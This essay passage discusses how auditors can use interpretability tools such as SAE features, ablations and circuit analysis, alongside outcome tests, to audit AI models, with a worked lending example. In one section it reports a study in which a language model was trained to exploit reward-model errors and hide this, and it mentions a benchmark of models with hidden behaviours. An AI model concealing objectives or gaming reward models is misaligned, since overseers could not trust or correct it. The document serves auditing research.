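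An auditor can use an unnamed feature to decide where to look, but not to work out what changed. The auditor should in any case list the applicants whose decisions differ between the versions, since this takes almost no work.

### A feature that drives refusals

Suppose a lender's model processes 100,000 applications. Feature 4117 is active in 4,000 of them, and nobody has found a name for it that passes a test. The model refuses 1,520 of these 4,000 applicants, or 38%. When the auditor ablates the feature and reruns the model, the model refuses 920 of them, or 23%.

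The drop of 600 is a net figure, so ablation might have turned 700 refusals into acceptances and 100 acceptances into refusals. The auditor should compare each applicant's two decisions and report both counts, along with the effect of ablating random features of similar strength. If the applications are a random sample and every change went in the same direction, the drop is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points.

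| Possible statement in the audit report | May the auditor make it? |
|---|---|
| Feature 4117 is active in 4% of these applications | Yes, with the model version, the SAE and the threshold |
| Ablating it reduces refusals among those applicants from 1,520 to 920 | Yes, with the type of ablation and the comparison with random features |
| Women lose more from it than men | Only if the applications record sex and the numbers bear it out; no name is necessary |
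| The lender wrongly refused 600 people | No, because the feature may detect a real risk of default |
| The lender refused this applicant because of a particular fact about them | No |

The fourth statement is hard to test because people who didn't get a loan have no repayment record. But 2,480 applicants with an active feature did get one, so an auditor can compare their default rate with that of other borrowers with the same score, again without naming the feature. If they default less often, the feature is probably making the model too harsh.

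An unnamed detector is not enough for the last statement. Suppose ablating the feature changes Ben's refusal into an acceptance but leaves Anna's in place. The feature was decisive only for Ben, but he can't learn from "feature 4117 was active" which of his answers mattered, whether the lender recorded it correctly or what he could change. Nor can the auditor use a name that fits most of the 4,000, since it might be false for Ben. The rules on credit decisions require reasons in words that are true of the individual case.

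The lender can give Ben a reason without naming the feature by rerunning his application with one answer changed at a time. If changing "months at current address" from 5 to 14 switches the feature off and reverses the decision, the lender can tell him so, and Ben can check the figure. This works because the questions on a form already have names. It wouldn't work for an X-ray, where the inputs are pixels and changing one of them means nothing to a patient. A reason has to name something about the person, which may be an input rather than a unit.

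An audit cannot safely rely on a language model's own account of its reasons. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, agents stated how far they were from liquidation in 45.0% of the turns in which they opened a position, but the position size stayed the same because a fixed setting determined it. The paper also found that positions with such a statement were liquidated more often than those without (5.8% against 1.2%).

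### Contesting a decision

To contest a refusal, a person must be able to argue that the reason is untrue or shouldn't count. Ben can't do either if the only reason he is given is a feature number. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) lists enabling such challenges as one purpose of an audit, so an audit that leaves the features unnamed doesn't serve that purpose for individuals.

A regulator or a consumer group is in a stronger position, because it can put the figure of 600 to the lender and demand that it justify the feature or remove it. Diakopoulos argues that an organisation has less room to dispute what an audit means when it can't fault the audit's quality. A doubtful name would give the lender something to fault. If the auditor called feature 4117 "single parents" and the lender showed that a third of the 4,000 weren't single parents, the two sides would argue about the name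 instead of the 600 refusals. The auditor may do better to leave the feature unnamed and publish the counts.

### Looking for a problem that nobody has described

In monitoring, the hazard is known, so someone can annotate examples of it. An auditor looking for an unknown problem can't do this, and reading every feature's examples would take years, so names are most useful here, even if some are wrong.

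Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit mistakes in reward models and to conceal this. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

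An SAE helped because people could go from a suspicious response to the features active on it, and then to the training documents that most activated those features. Some of these documents explicitly described the reward models' mistakes. Labels made features quicker to find, but the evidence was in the documents, which a team could have found without using the labels. The study doesn't measure how much the labels added. The team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so comparing the teams can't separate the benefit of looking inside the model from the benefit of reading its training data.

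Later work has made it somewhat easier to find a motive of this kind without the training data. An AI agent did better with natural language autoencoders, which produce text, than with other interpretability tools, though most attempts still failed. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to corroborate what the generated text suggested. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, gives less support for examining a model's internals. The AI agent that investigated these models did best with tools that sent them many varied prompts.

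### Claiming that nothing harmful was missed

Neither named nor unnamed detectors can support this claim. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) shows how a reasonable search can find nothing. It gave language models financial documents, some containing an important fact about risk, and measured the activity of the 24 SAE features that responded most to sentences about risk. At the fact itself, these features were about 60 times as active as in a neutral document when the document was short, and about 30 times as active when it was long. At the point where the model made its decision, they were no more active than for a neutral document, even at document lengths where the fact did affect the decision.

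An auditor who checked only the decision point would have concluded that the risk did not affect the decision. But the information may have reached the decision through other features, or through something the SAE does not capture.

Researchers who build these tools are also wary of such claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* expresses doubt that current methods are enough for the failures that matter most. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse engineering to narrower practical problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, is concerned that people might treat interpretability as a silver bullet, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in its introduction to an interview with him.

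Outcome tests have the same problem. If an auditor finds no harm in 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. For a lender with a million applicants a year, that is about 1,000 people. An auditor can honestly report which hazards the audit looked for, how often each test finds a hazard that is present, and which kinds of input nobody tried. Planting known faults in copies of the model, as Marks and colleagues did, is a good way to measure how often a test finds a hazard.

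### Would another auditor reach the same result?

An audit loses much of its value if two competent auditors would report different findings. Mahale measured how often this happens with circuits, sets of connections inside a network that together are supposed to account for a behaviour. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

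Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as how to ablate components and how to measure success, and took every option from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under the AI Act. The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements:

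flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ *N*(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of analyses and each *n* counts those that led to one particular statement. If six of ten auditors filed one statement and four filed another, the rate would be 1 − (30 + 12) ÷ 90, or 53%. Mahale's result was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour mainly to the early layers. The runner-up, with 28.5%, attributed it to the late layers.

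That figure depends partly on the statements including the circuit's size, which varies with the analyst's choices. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 27.1%. This seems the fairer figure for the question of where the behaviour happens, but it would still mean that more than one in four pairs of auditors disagreed. Making everyone use the same measure of success lowered the rate less, to 59.4%. Random circuits of equal size produced more disagreement, so the circuits weren't pure noise.

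Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a large share of defensible analyses agree on it. The leading statement in the study reached 41.1%, just over half of the most lenient threshold, 80%. But the study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160M, but had not done so when the study came out in August 2026.

Evidence about single units might be more consistent across auditors. Anyone who ablates the same feature in the same way, using the same model, SAE and applications, will find that refusals fall from 1,520 to 920. Two auditors who picked different features would report different findings, but both could be true, whereas "early layers" and "late layers" are conflicting answers to the same question.

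An auditor of units has just as many choices to make. Setting the feature to its average instead of zero might leave 1,100 refusals instead of 920. A new SAE might split the feature in two. Researchers have found that scores for feature names often change with the random sample of text, and Noël found that rewording the prompts could reverse the trend that a direction showed across model sizes.

Nobody seems to have measured how an analyst's choices in studying units affect the statement that is finally filed. An experiment could combine five SAEs, three ways of choosing a feature, two types of ablation and four thresholds, then test whether the 120 analyses agree on which applicants lose out. It would have to compare applicants because feature numbers don't correspond across SAEs. The counts would probably be more stable than the names, because naming adds another set of choices, but that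 is a guess.

### Simpler models, outcome tests or better standards

Some critics would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched a model everywhere would be as complicated as the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person who receives it can't tell where. Rudin also disputes that simple models have to be less accurate. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts.

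The argument is strongest in lending, because the questions on a form already have meanings and lenders have long experience with scorecards. An auditor can test it by fitting a scorecard to the same data and measuring how much accuracy the lender would lose. If the loss is very small, it's hard to justify using a model that relies on feature 4117. The argument is weaker for X-rays and free text, where the raw inputs have no useful names. A readable model can still be unfair, for example by giving points for a postcode that stands in for ethnicity, so it needs testing too.

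Others would rely on outcome tests. Diakopoulos says an auditor must at least be able to run the model and observe its outputs, and that access to the weights and training data adds value in some cases. Outcome tests measure what happens to people, and they don't depend on unsettled questions about SAEs. They are enough for most of the lending example, since the auditor could find a group with a high refusal rate without looking inside the model. But they cover only the inputs and groups that someone thought to test. Evidence from inside the model can suggest others, as it does here with the 4,000 applicants, and outcome tests can then establish whether those people fare worse than they should.

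Lan and colleagues want to improve the internal evidence itself. They point to two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of how the same behaviour works inside a network. A third study found both partly right but impossible to compare, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and failed results, and gradually develop guidelines for auditors. One precedent they cite is GRADE, a system for rating the quality of medical evidence. Their early guidelines include following a probe with an intervention, and checking an SAE feature's recall in case other features activate instead of it in some cases.

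Auditors may agree because they all follow the same procedure, even if the procedure is wrong. Lan and colleagues partly share this concern. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they don't want anyone to rely on an audit system before it has been shown to work in practice. For now, an auditor who reports an unnamed feature can at least hand over the SAE, the threshold, the list of affected applications and the code for the ablation, so the lender's own experts can try to disprove the finding.
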